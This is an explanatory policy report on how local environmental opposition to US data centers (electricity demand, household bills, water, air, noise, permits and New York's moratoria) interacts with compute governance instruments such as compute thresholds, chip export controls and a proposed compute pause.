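# Environmental Opposition to AI Data Centers and Its Effect on Compute Governance

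## Compute governance and the dispute over data centers

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence through compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Governments that practice it restrict who may buy or rent advanced chips and place legal duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation. They are mainly concerned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, might cause large-scale harm through misuse or a loss of human control.

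The chips sit in data centers, which are now the subject of a separate conflict. Residents, environmental groups and elected officials, especially in the United States, oppose new data centers over electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. Their opposition has begun to change permits, reporting rules, elections and federal law. Compute governance and this opposition both act on data centers, so a change won by one can affect what the other can do.

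### Why compute is a handle

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to make a frontier model. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and send across a border in minutes. Compute requires chips, which are physical goods that companies have to manufacture, ship, house and power, and only one company can use a chip at a time. The supply of chips is also concentrated. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of the world's leading AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

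The number of chips follows from simple arithmetic. Training builds a model, while inference runs the finished model for users or for research. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, or single floating-point operations. If N chips each perform at most p operations per second, and the run lasts t seconds and achieves a fraction u of that peak, its total compute is

C = N × p × u × t.

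Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilization (u), a common assumption for large runs, and a duration (t) of ninety days, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 of these chips. With their servers and cooling, they draw around 45 megawatts. Newer chips reduce the number needed severalfold, but the run still requires an industrial building and a high-capacity grid connection. *Special Compute Zones*, a proposal for siting data centers from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites a similar estimate of about 35 megawatts, enough for a small town, to train a model on the scale of Google's Gemini Ultra.

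In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that testing finished models is not enough, because tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of, whereas a regulator can measure compute and act before a dangerous model exists. They concede that compute is only a proxy for danger. Algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount of compute a given capability needs, so a fixed limit becomes outdated. They propose that experts use broad capability tests to recalibrate the limit, which can be adjusted when a model reaches a known score with less compute than its predecessors. They leave open which tests would be suitable.

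The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the United States has nearly 75 percent of the world's AI compute and the European Union about 5 percent. These figures are rough because the underlying sample covered only about a fifth of global AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Still, the gap is large enough that a zoning fight in the United States matters more to frontier AI than a similar fight almost anywhere else.

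### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law places duties on a model or its developer. To apply one, a regulator needs to know the total compute of a training run. The developer knows that figure best and in practice has to supply it. The regulator does not need to know which data center held the chips.

The EU's AI Act has the most developed system of compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²³ FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, indicates that a model is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.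 A provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and if the Commission agrees, these extra duties lapse. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

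California and New York set the threshold ten times higher and also apply a company-size test. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Since Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has closely followed SB 53. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* describes two tiers of duties and explains that the heavier tier, which includes publishing and following a safety framework, applies to "large frontier developers".

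| Law | Compute line | Additional test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the Commission can designate models below the line | In force, with fines available since August 2, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

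Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a late amendment replaced New York's compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier description by the law firm Jones Walker also included a test of $100 million in compute costs. The March amendments then aligned key definitions with California's law, which has no such test. Compute still determines which models count as frontier models in both states, but it no longer determines by itself which developers must meet the full requirements. A young company with little revenue can therefore train a very large model under the lighter tier.

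In Europe the worry is that the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold now covers too many models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would carry the systemic-risk duties. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had not committed to updating it. The first figure counts providers and the second counts models, so they do not strictly conflict, but coverage is clearly growing.

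The timing of notification is a further difficulty. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025) proposes that developers give notice when they commit resources to a training run, before training starts. A regulator would then learn of a frontier model at about the time someone reserves data center space for it.

### Reporting, customer checks and licenses

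Cluster reporting is the form of compute governance most closely tied to the data center itself. It requires the owner of a cluster, a set of chips wired together to work on one job, to disclose its location and maximum computing speed. That speed, measured in operations per second, indicates how large a training run the site could host, whether or not one has started. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no comparable federal requirement appears to have replaced it.

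Customer checks, often called "know your customer" rules, require a cloud provider to find out who its customers are, who owns them and how much compute they use. They matter because a company can train a model on rented chips without owning any. In US law, these checks exist as conditions on chip exports. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. As a condition, the Chinese importer must vet its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). These checks are meant to keep out barred organizations, and they can show who rents the chips without showing whether the tenant tests its models for danger.

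A government could require developers to get a license before training a model above some size. It would then need to know their plans and safety measures in advance and be able to stop unapproved runs. None of the three laws in the table goes that far. The EU requires notice and can restrict a model's access to the market, but developers can start training without waiting for approval. The licenses that governments do issue cover the movement of chips.

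### Chip export controls and the remote-access rule

Export controls require the least knowledge of AI development. The government must know what a chip can do, where it is going and who will end up with it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that the license requirement also covers Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese developer could still rent American chips in someone else's data center in Malaysia without importing or owning them.

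*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Officials decide applications case by case. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips, the duty to get a license passes to the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer. Operators that served such customers before the rule was published have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

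"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. They would draw about one megawatt and, at 40 percent of peak speed, would need a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that splitting the chips among sites does not avoid the rule, because the total includes all "linked data centers" that share work over a network. The threshold is very low for AI data centers, since large ones draw hundreds of megawatts.

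The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion to other users. Companies with US headquarters are exempt as long as exporters file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The rule formally rescinds the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced, including its control on the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

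Of all the instruments in force, this rule comes closest to addressing what happens inside a data center and for whom. It is triggered by the customer's nationality and the volume of compute, so it would not apply to an American or European developer training a dangerous model. It is also an export rule aimed at overseas facilities, so it largely doesn't cover the American data centers involved in local disputes.

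### A pause enforced through compute

The most demanding form of compute governance would be an international agreement to stop AI training above a set size. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, propose a three-part version called a "Compute Pause Button". Hardware changes would restrict chips, for example by capping the total FLOP they perform, requiring a valid license to run, or allowing connections only to a fixed set of other chips. A global registry and customer checks would trace each chip from the factory to its user. Export controls and production quotas would give the system legal force.

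The paper compares enforcing such a pause to enforcing tax law. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look afterward for evasion. A pause would likewise need a rule on permitted compute, mechanisms that block forbidden runs in advance, and inspections that detect any that weren't blocked. Without inspections, a government that suspects its rival of cheating has good reason to cheat too.

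Nothing of the kind exists in law. By the paper's own account, some of the mechanisms, particularly the hardware ones, are not ready for use, and the paper does not assume that the political will exists. Diplomacy has so far produced more modest results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the EU was backing an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries. The US government was resisting international regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the EU was looking to a global deal after the US midterm elections. A monitoring body could carry out inspections under a pause, but its members would first have to agree on what it should inspect.

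### The dispute over data centers

A hyperscale data center can use as much electricity as a city, and it is often built in a place with little other industry. Residents object to the hum of cooling equipment, the exhaust from gas turbines and backup generators, and the water that some cooling systems evaporate. The utility's other customers fear that they will have to help pay for power plants and transmission lines that only the data center needs. Developers point to the tax revenue and construction jobs they bring and offer to cover those infrastructure costs themselves. Many national politicians see data centers as a strategic asset in competition with China.

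Many bodies make decisions about data centers. Local boards rule on land use, state commissions set electricity rates, environmental agencies issue air and water permits, and some governments have adopted moratoria, or temporary halts to permits or construction. The conflict has since reached state legislatures and Congress, where one bill would tie a national moratorium to AI safety conditions. But most of the officials who decide whether a data center gets built have no mandate to ask about the models that will run in it.

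### Regulating buildings and regulating models

Environmental rules cover what goes into a data center and how it affects its neighbors, while compute governance covers what is computed inside and by whom. For example, two adjacent 200-megawatt data centers with the same cooling and the same power contract would be subject to the same noise ordinance, water permit terms and electricity tariff, even if one streamed video and the other trained a frontier model. If the training run moved to a desert site with its own solar panels and no neighbors, nearly all the local objections would disappear, but the duties under SB 53 or the AI Act would not change.

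Siting rules for data centers could also depend on what the chips are used for. The Centre for Future Generations proposes zones in which a data center would get its permits within 180 days if it met conditions on matters such as noise, water efficiency and energy sourcing. The zones would also have three security tiers based on workload, with stricter protection for training a large foundation model than for ordinary commercial use. However, the proposal aims to speed up construction, and its security tiers would protect models from theft and sabotage without addressing whether those models should be trained. The AI Act also overlaps slightly with environmental regulation, since the technical documentation it requires must cover a model's energy consumption.

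Opposition to data centers could still strengthen or weaken oversight of frontier models. It would help if it produced information, powers or political support that an AI regulator could use. Good evidence would be a reporting rule that reveals who operates a cluster and how many chips it has, a permit that depends on the developer's safety practices, or legislators who became interested in AI because of electricity bills and then voted to regulate models. A construction delay would help only if it slowed frontier training and someone used the extra time to improve oversight. A change should be attributed to the dispute only if it probably would not have happened otherwise, which rules out much of what governments were already doing about chips and China.

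The opposition would hinder oversight if it moved compute out of regulators' sight or weakened the laws they rely on. One sign would be developers responding to refusals by moving frontier training to countries with weaker rules or spreading it across sites that are harder to find. Another would be a federal law, written to overcome local resistance, that also preempted (overrode) state laws such as SB 53. The opposition could also draw legislators' attention away from frontier AI. That is harder to measure, but one sign would be legislatures passing a bill on utility rates and dropping the one on frontier models.

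Given the mismatch, the natural starting assumption is that environmental opposition has no effect on compute governance, but this is also the hardest result to establish. The evidence would be that frontier training continues at the same scale and speed after a wave of refusals, and that new data center laws would treat the two buildings on neighboring lots identically. Even a single case can be hard to interpret. A moratorium might delay one American campus by a year and send its chips to the Persian Gulf. The effect on governance would then depend on what American regulators could have learned or required if the campus had opened as planned.

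## The complaints about electricity, water and bills

Researchers have studied electricity use and household bills most closely among the complaints about data centers. There are decent annual totals for water use but very few daily figures, and the evidence on air pollution, noise and land is mostly local.

### Electricity demand

The most detailed national estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country's data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity. The researchers used sales data, not meter readings, to estimate how many servers of each type were running. They then multiplied each count by the average power that type draws and added a margin for cooling and other overhead.

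For 2030 the same method gives 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, with an outer range of 521 to 843 TWh. If inference servers are busier and draw more power when idle than assumed, that alone would add a fifth. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, gives 9 to 17 percent. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) had forecast only about 430 TWh, and Smith and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips will ship. Their forecast assumes that current trends continue and leaves out changes in regulation or grid supply, so it can't show what local opposition might prevent.

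Worldwide, data centers' share of electricity demand is much smaller. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that their use will grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, when it would be around 3 percent of global demand. Within the United States, the load varies widely by state. Data centers already use more than 20 percent of Virginia's electricity, and S&P Global (2026) expected their demand during 2026 to grow by more than half in Ohio and Iowa and to more than double in Indiana.

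Such clusters can also disturb the grid. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 3 gigawatts of data centers disconnected from the grid in July 2026 after a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia. It was the largest such event on record, and voltage rose across the region before operators restored normal conditions.

### How the costs reach household bills

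Regulators set a utility's rates so that its revenue covers its costs. In the simplest case, the average rate is total cost divided by electricity sold, C / Q. A new data center adds some cost, ΔC, and some sales, ΔQ. The average rate falls if ΔC / ΔQ is less than C / Q and rises if it is more. Serving a data center can therefore lower everyone's rates if the utility has spare power plants and lines, but it may raise them if the utility has to build new lines and substations and regulators don't make the data center pay for them. Congress has also considered whether data centers should pay these costs.

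Wholesale markets add a second route, which is clearest in PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Every seller receives the same price, so a little extra demand can raise the cost of the whole supply. According to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next. The three auctions since then cleared at or near $330, where temporary caps held the price down. In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 megawatts at $325, and the total follows from

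138,318 × $325 × 365 ≈ $16.4 billion.

At the 2024 price, the same capacity would have cost about $1.5 billion.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the July total to data centers (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). Over the last four auctions, data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion total. Much of their share is for data centers that have not been built. Utility Dive reported that these accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion tied to data centers in the December 2025 auction. State ratepayer advocates and the monitor therefore asked PJM in November 2026 to delay its next auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

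Other analyses also blame factors besides data centers. The consulting firm E3 attributed about half of the first big price jump to load growth and the rest to causes such as plant retirements and changes in market rules. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue that errors in PJM's planning model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. These figures are not shares of one total. The monitor estimates what the auction would have cost without data centers, with everything else held fixed. When supply is tight, removing any one of several causes can lower the price a lot, so the separate effects can add up to more than the total increase.

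The auction total also overstates what customers pay, because utilities that own plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price (PJM, 2026). A better guide is the monitor's estimate that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent, to PJM's wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, counting only capacity costs (Utility Dive, 2026). An average US household uses about 10,600 kilowatt-hours a year, so it would pay roughly $110 more a year if its utility passed on the full amount.

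### What studies find about bills

Most studies of past bills have not found an increase. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers lowered residential rates by about 6 percent for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. Developers may choose states where power is cheap for other reasons, which would make data centers appear to lower rates, so the study predicts each state's data center growth from the length of highway it was due to receive under a 1947 federal plan. This method assumes that, after accounting for population and economic output, the plan affects today's electricity prices only through data centers. That is a strong assumption, since highways also attract factories and warehouses. The statistical link between highways and data centers is also fairly weak. Watten works for EPRI, whose members include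 utilities.

Researchers at Rutgers (2026) used a different method and also found an effect near zero. They compared household bills in ZIP codes that gained a data center with bills in places that had previously paid similar amounts, and found an increase of about $0.90 a month. At the level of whole utilities, where regulators set rates, they found either a $0.35 increase or a $2.00 decrease, depending on how they weighted the data. None of these results was statistically significant.

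The history may be a poor guide to the future. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before the high PJM capacity prices took effect, and they warn that limits on new supply could reverse the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) reports that rates in North Dakota fell between 2019 and 2024, partly because data centers and other large customers helped cover fixed costs. It also reports that rates in PJM's territory rose by up to 20 percent in the summer of 2025, partly because of expected data center demand.

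In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled 371 announced projects in Texas, totaling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. They placed each project at its reported location on a model of the state's grid, worked out the cheapest way to expand the system, and calculated the effect on household costs. In their main case, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or about $16 for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a month. With weather from other years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour.

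About 68 percent of that increase comes from higher wholesale prices and 32 percent from charges for new transmission. If many projects fall through and a quarter of the announced load is added, the wholesale part drops only from 1.12 cents to 0.67 cents. Together, the studies suggest that data centers did little to raise the average bill while the grid had spare capacity. Good evidence now supports the complaint in regions where supply is short.

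### Water, by the year and by the day

The Congressional Research Service reports that a 100-megawatt data center directly uses about as much water as 2,600 households. It started from an IEA estimate of 6,500 households and subtracted the 60 percent that was water used at power plants. The result is an average over different kinds of cooling, and real sites vary a great deal. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures for five of the largest operators, which consumed between 0.10 and 1.36 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing in 2024.

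A town of 2,600 households has perhaps 6,500 people. A 100-megawatt site there, running at full load, would use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. If it withdrew water at the average rate of those five operators, about 0.71 liters per kilowatt-hour, it would take about 1.7 million liters, or 450,000 gallons, a day. According to a federal survey, water systems serving 3,301 to 10,000 people have an average of 680,000 gallons of spare capacity on their busiest day, so on these averages the town could supply the site.

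But the site's water use rises above its average in hot weather, when the town's residents are also using the most. Han and colleagues estimate that a data center's highest daily use is between 3 and 10 times its average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for other customers as a group. Even at the low end, the site would need 1.35 million gallons on the hottest day, twice what the system can spare. That is in the middle of their range of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons for a 100-megawatt site with evaporative cooling. The survey dates from 2006, though Han and colleagues argue that conditions are similar or tighter now.

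Cutting a data center's annual water use can leave its peak demand largely unchanged. The developers of one planned AI data center in Wisconsin expect it to average only 23,000 gallons a day, because it will need water for at most 480 hours a year, but they have requested 700,000 gallons of daily capacity.

People who think the water problem is exaggerated point to annual totals. In Han and colleagues' own baseline, US data centers would withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, about 0.6 to 1.1 percent of what public water systems withdraw. Crop irrigation accounts for about 43 percent of all water withdrawn in the country. Larger figures for data centers often include water used at power plants, most of which was never drinkable. The problem is also cheap to fix by the industry's standards. Han and colleagues value the new water capacity needed through 2030 at around $10 billion, or up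 to $58 billion if growth is high and efficiency does not improve, while the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025.

Han and colleagues reply that data centers cannot draw on a single national water supply. There are about 50,000 separate community water systems, and a surplus in one is of little use to another. In Newton County, Georgia, developers asked for more water than the county had available, and a water authority official said, "we just don't have the water". Finding a new source and bringing it into service can take 20 years. Data centers also evaporate about three-quarters of the water they withdraw, while other public water users consume about 12 percent and return the rest. The 2030 withdrawals would therefore make up 4 to 7 percent of public systems' consumption.

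Data centers use a small share of the country's water, so critics of the water complaints are right that each new one shouldn't be treated as a threat to the national supply. Their argument is weaker for a small local water system on a hot afternoon. Most operators publish only annual figures, often for the whole company, so a town usually can't use them to judge the effect on its own system.

### Air, noise and land

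Developers who can't get a grid connection quickly enough are installing their own gas generators. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* reports that the research firm Cleanview found a third of planned US data centers would use on-site ("behind-the-meter") power, mostly from gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, though only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have started clearing land or building.

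*Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) compiles emission factors for the fuels involved. Per unit of electricity, a diesel generator without pollution controls emits about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide, which irritates the lungs and helps form smog, as a gas plant does. But diesel backup units run for few hours, while a gas plant that serves as the main supply runs all year. At the paper's gas factor, 100 megawatts of continuous supply would emit around 290 metric tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This estimate is rough because the factor comes from small boilers without controls, and a modern turbine with a catalytic filter emits much less. Neighbors' exposure also depends on the wind, the height of the stacks and the distance to the nearest house.

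Noise measurements near data centers range from 40 to 59 decibels in the studies that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid reviewed. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guideline for avoiding outdoor annoyance is 55 decibels, but this is a day-and-night average that counts night noise more heavily, so a single reading can't be compared with it directly. The evidence comes from individual sites, and nobody appears to have surveyed exposure systematically. Residents often describe a constant hum, which may bother them more than the decibel level suggests.

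The effect on land is even harder to quantify, because people usually object to losing a particular field or view. The two authors treat land-use change as a local effect that varies by region. EPRI finds that new capacity is spreading to more states as developers look for available land and power, especially for large AI training centers.

### Remedies that leave the models alone

Companies can meet nearly all of these complaints with equipment, money or a different site.

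| Complaint | What a company can do | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on the grid | Install batteries, smooth out swings in demand, move flexible jobs to quieter hours | More equipment; some jobs finish later |
| Household bills | Pay for grid upgrades and supply its own new power | Some effect on wholesale prices remains |
| Water | Use dry cooling, or pay for pipes and treatment plants | More electricity in hot weather, or years of construction |
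| Air pollution | Fit exhaust controls, replace diesel with batteries, wait for a grid connection | Delay, and more demand on the grid |
| Noise | Run fans below full speed, enclose generators, build farther from homes | More cooling equipment or more land |
| Land | Choose another site | Longer distance to users, which matters little for training |

Bills are the hardest of these complaints to resolve fully. Seven large technology companies promised to pay for grid upgrades when they signed the White House "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" in March 2026, but transmission charges make up only 0.52 cents of the 1.64-cent increase in Zhou and colleagues' model. Letting developers build gas plants beside the data centers reduces the total increase to 0.92 cents. If the companies also paid for all the transmission, about 0.46 cents would remain, which they or the state would have to refund some other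 way. PJM's plan to buy extra capacity in a special "backstop" auction also depends on states shielding households from the cost, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*.

Closed-loop cooling can also consume a lot of water. The loop reuses the water that carries heat away from the servers, but some sites evaporate more water to release that heat outside. A data center under construction in Indiana has a closed loop and an allocation of 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, avoid this evaporation. However, industry figures suggest that water-cooled sites use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer, so a town that gets a developer to use less water may add to the strain on its grid. On-site gas power involves a similar tradeoff, since it helps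 with bills but worsens air quality. It is also expensive because, by the IEA's calculation, a reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center's demand.

None of these trade-offs requires a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to train a smaller one. Mughees and colleagues say that better control of storage and timing can help with grid strain "with no change to the computational service delivered". If a company can settle a complaint this way, the complaint gives nobody lasting influence over the risks of its models.

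The exception might be an objection to the total amount of electricity that AI uses, whoever pays for it and however clean it is. A company could meet that objection only by using less electricity, and a firm cap on megawatts would limit compute. The cap would still be a poor limit on what models can do, because it would go out of date just as a fixed compute threshold does. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year.

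In the meantime, slow construction gives opponents some bargaining power. Gas turbines are in short supply, and the Indiana site may not run at full capacity until its water supply arrives, which local authorities expect in 2031. That limit applies equally to every model the company trains there.

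## Permits and moratoria

Opponents have the most bargaining power before construction starts, when a developer still needs several public bodies to approve the project. A large American data center usually needs zoning approval, a building permit, an air permit, a water supply and a grid connection. Different bodies control these approvals, and the law limits what each may consider.

### The approvals a large data center needs

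City councils and county boards decide whether a data center may be built on a particular site, using powers that state laws give them to protect public health, safety and welfare. If the zoning code already allows data centers there, the developer may not need a vote. Otherwise the developer must request a special-use permit or a rezoning, and the decision on that request is usually opponents' best chance to stop the project. For a special-use permit, the board must apply the criteria in its code and cite evidence, so a court may overturn a refusal based only on the number of objectors. A rezoning is a legislative decision, and courts rarely force a council to grant one. In some states residents can also put a rezoning to a referendum.

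The local building department then checks the plans against construction, fire and electrical codes. Its decision is ministerial, so officials must issue the permit if the plans comply. Opponents can do little at this stage except argue that the plans differ from what the board approved.

A state or regional agency issues the air permit under the Clean Air Act, mainly for backup diesel generators and on-site gas turbines. In areas that meet federal air standards, most kinds of facility that could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant in a year face a full federal-style review, which requires them to install the best available controls and model the effect on local air. At the rough emission rate used earlier for gas, supplying 100 megawatts continuously without controls would exceed that threshold. Developers often stay below it by fitting controls or accepting a binding limit on running hours.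 Opponents can comment, ask for a hearing and appeal, for example by arguing that several groups of generators should count as one facility.

A data center developer needs either a water supply agreement with the local utility or a state permit to pump from a well or river. A utility can refuse if it lacks capacity. A state agency considers the effect on other users, and in much of the West the holders of older water rights have priority. Opponents can contest the state permit or press a council to reject the supply agreement.

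The utility and the regional grid operator study whether the grid can carry the new load, and a state utility commission approves the terms of service. Utilities generally have a duty to serve customers who accept those terms, so they can more easily make a data center wait for upgrades than turn it away. Opponents can take part in commission hearings on rates and new transmission lines, but they seldom get a vote on an individual data center's connection.

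Officials can also halt connections for all data centers at once. The utility AEP Ohio had a moratorium on new data center connections until July 2025, and the AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* offers it as a model. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott directed ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to verify data center projects before advancing them, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). Projects totaling as much as 474 gigawatts were seeking to connect, more than five times the grid's record demand, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

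The Texas halt was milder than it first appeared. Pillsbury's *Texas Data Center Interconnections Audit Gate Governor Abbott Directive Update* explains that the state utility commission let ERCOT keep processing projects during the audit, and Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that the directive does not affect operating data centers. The audit covers water, tax breaks, on-site power, community effects and ownership. Utility Dive reported that officials aimed to file the results around December 10.

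### New York's executive order and the stricter bill

New York has gone further than any other state, with competing moratoria from its legislature and its governor. On June 4, 2026, the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which includes a one-year moratorium on state environmental permits for large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul had said in May that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium", but in July she announced her own and then campaigned on it (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*).

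Hochul signed Executive Order No. 62 on July 14 and did not sign the bill. A member of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in the state's grid queue, more than 8 gigawatts of which were added in 2025. It requires the Department of Environmental Conservation to stop processing certain permits until the Department of Public Service completes a statewide environmental impact statement.

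| | Executive order | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since July 14 | Awaiting the governor's decision |
| Size threshold | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Duration | Until the impact statement is final; no deadline | One year after taking effect |
| Approvals halted | Discretionary permits from the environmental department | All new approvals from that department, including registrations |
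| Projects spared | Those with applications complete before July 14 | Those under construction by the effective date |
| Exempt uses | Mainly manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Manufacturing; research at sites that a public research institution controls |

The order does not affect local permits and covers only discretionary state decisions, in which officials have to use judgment. A project that needs only a registration or coverage under an existing general permit can therefore proceed, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The firm also suggests that clients consider redesigning their projects to stay below 50 megawatts. The bill would block projects that need only a registration, because it forbids the department to issue any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval".

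It is unclear how long the order will last, because its text sets no deadline but the governor's press release describes a moratorium of up to one year. Phillips Lytle (2026) pointed out the mismatch on the day the governor signed the order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists other open questions, including whether a governor can suspend permitting this way and whether developers who have already invested heavily have a right to continue. The bill would end the moratorium after a year but give the state 18 months to finish its environmental report, so permits could resume before officials had the findings.

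The New York State Senate bill, the *Responsible data center development act* (2026), would also make permanent changes. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate rate class and charge that class for all the costs of serving it. Data centers of 5 megawatts or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040. Developers would have to hold a public hearing at least three months before receiving a permit, pay for improvements in the host community and follow wage rules. In her order, Hochul mostly asks agencies to study such measures. Her administration has suggested that communities negotiate benefits worth $1 million per megawatt, Campbell reports. That would be $50 million for the smallest site the order covers.

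Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, told Campbell that it supports Hochul's approach over the legislature's. President Trump opposed even Hochul's milder version, writing that the state had made "a terrible decision", according to PYMNTS's *New York's First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium May Not Be the Last*. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto the June bill, and its supporters rallied on December 2 to press her to sign it. Dalban (2026) wrote in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill was making its way to her desk.

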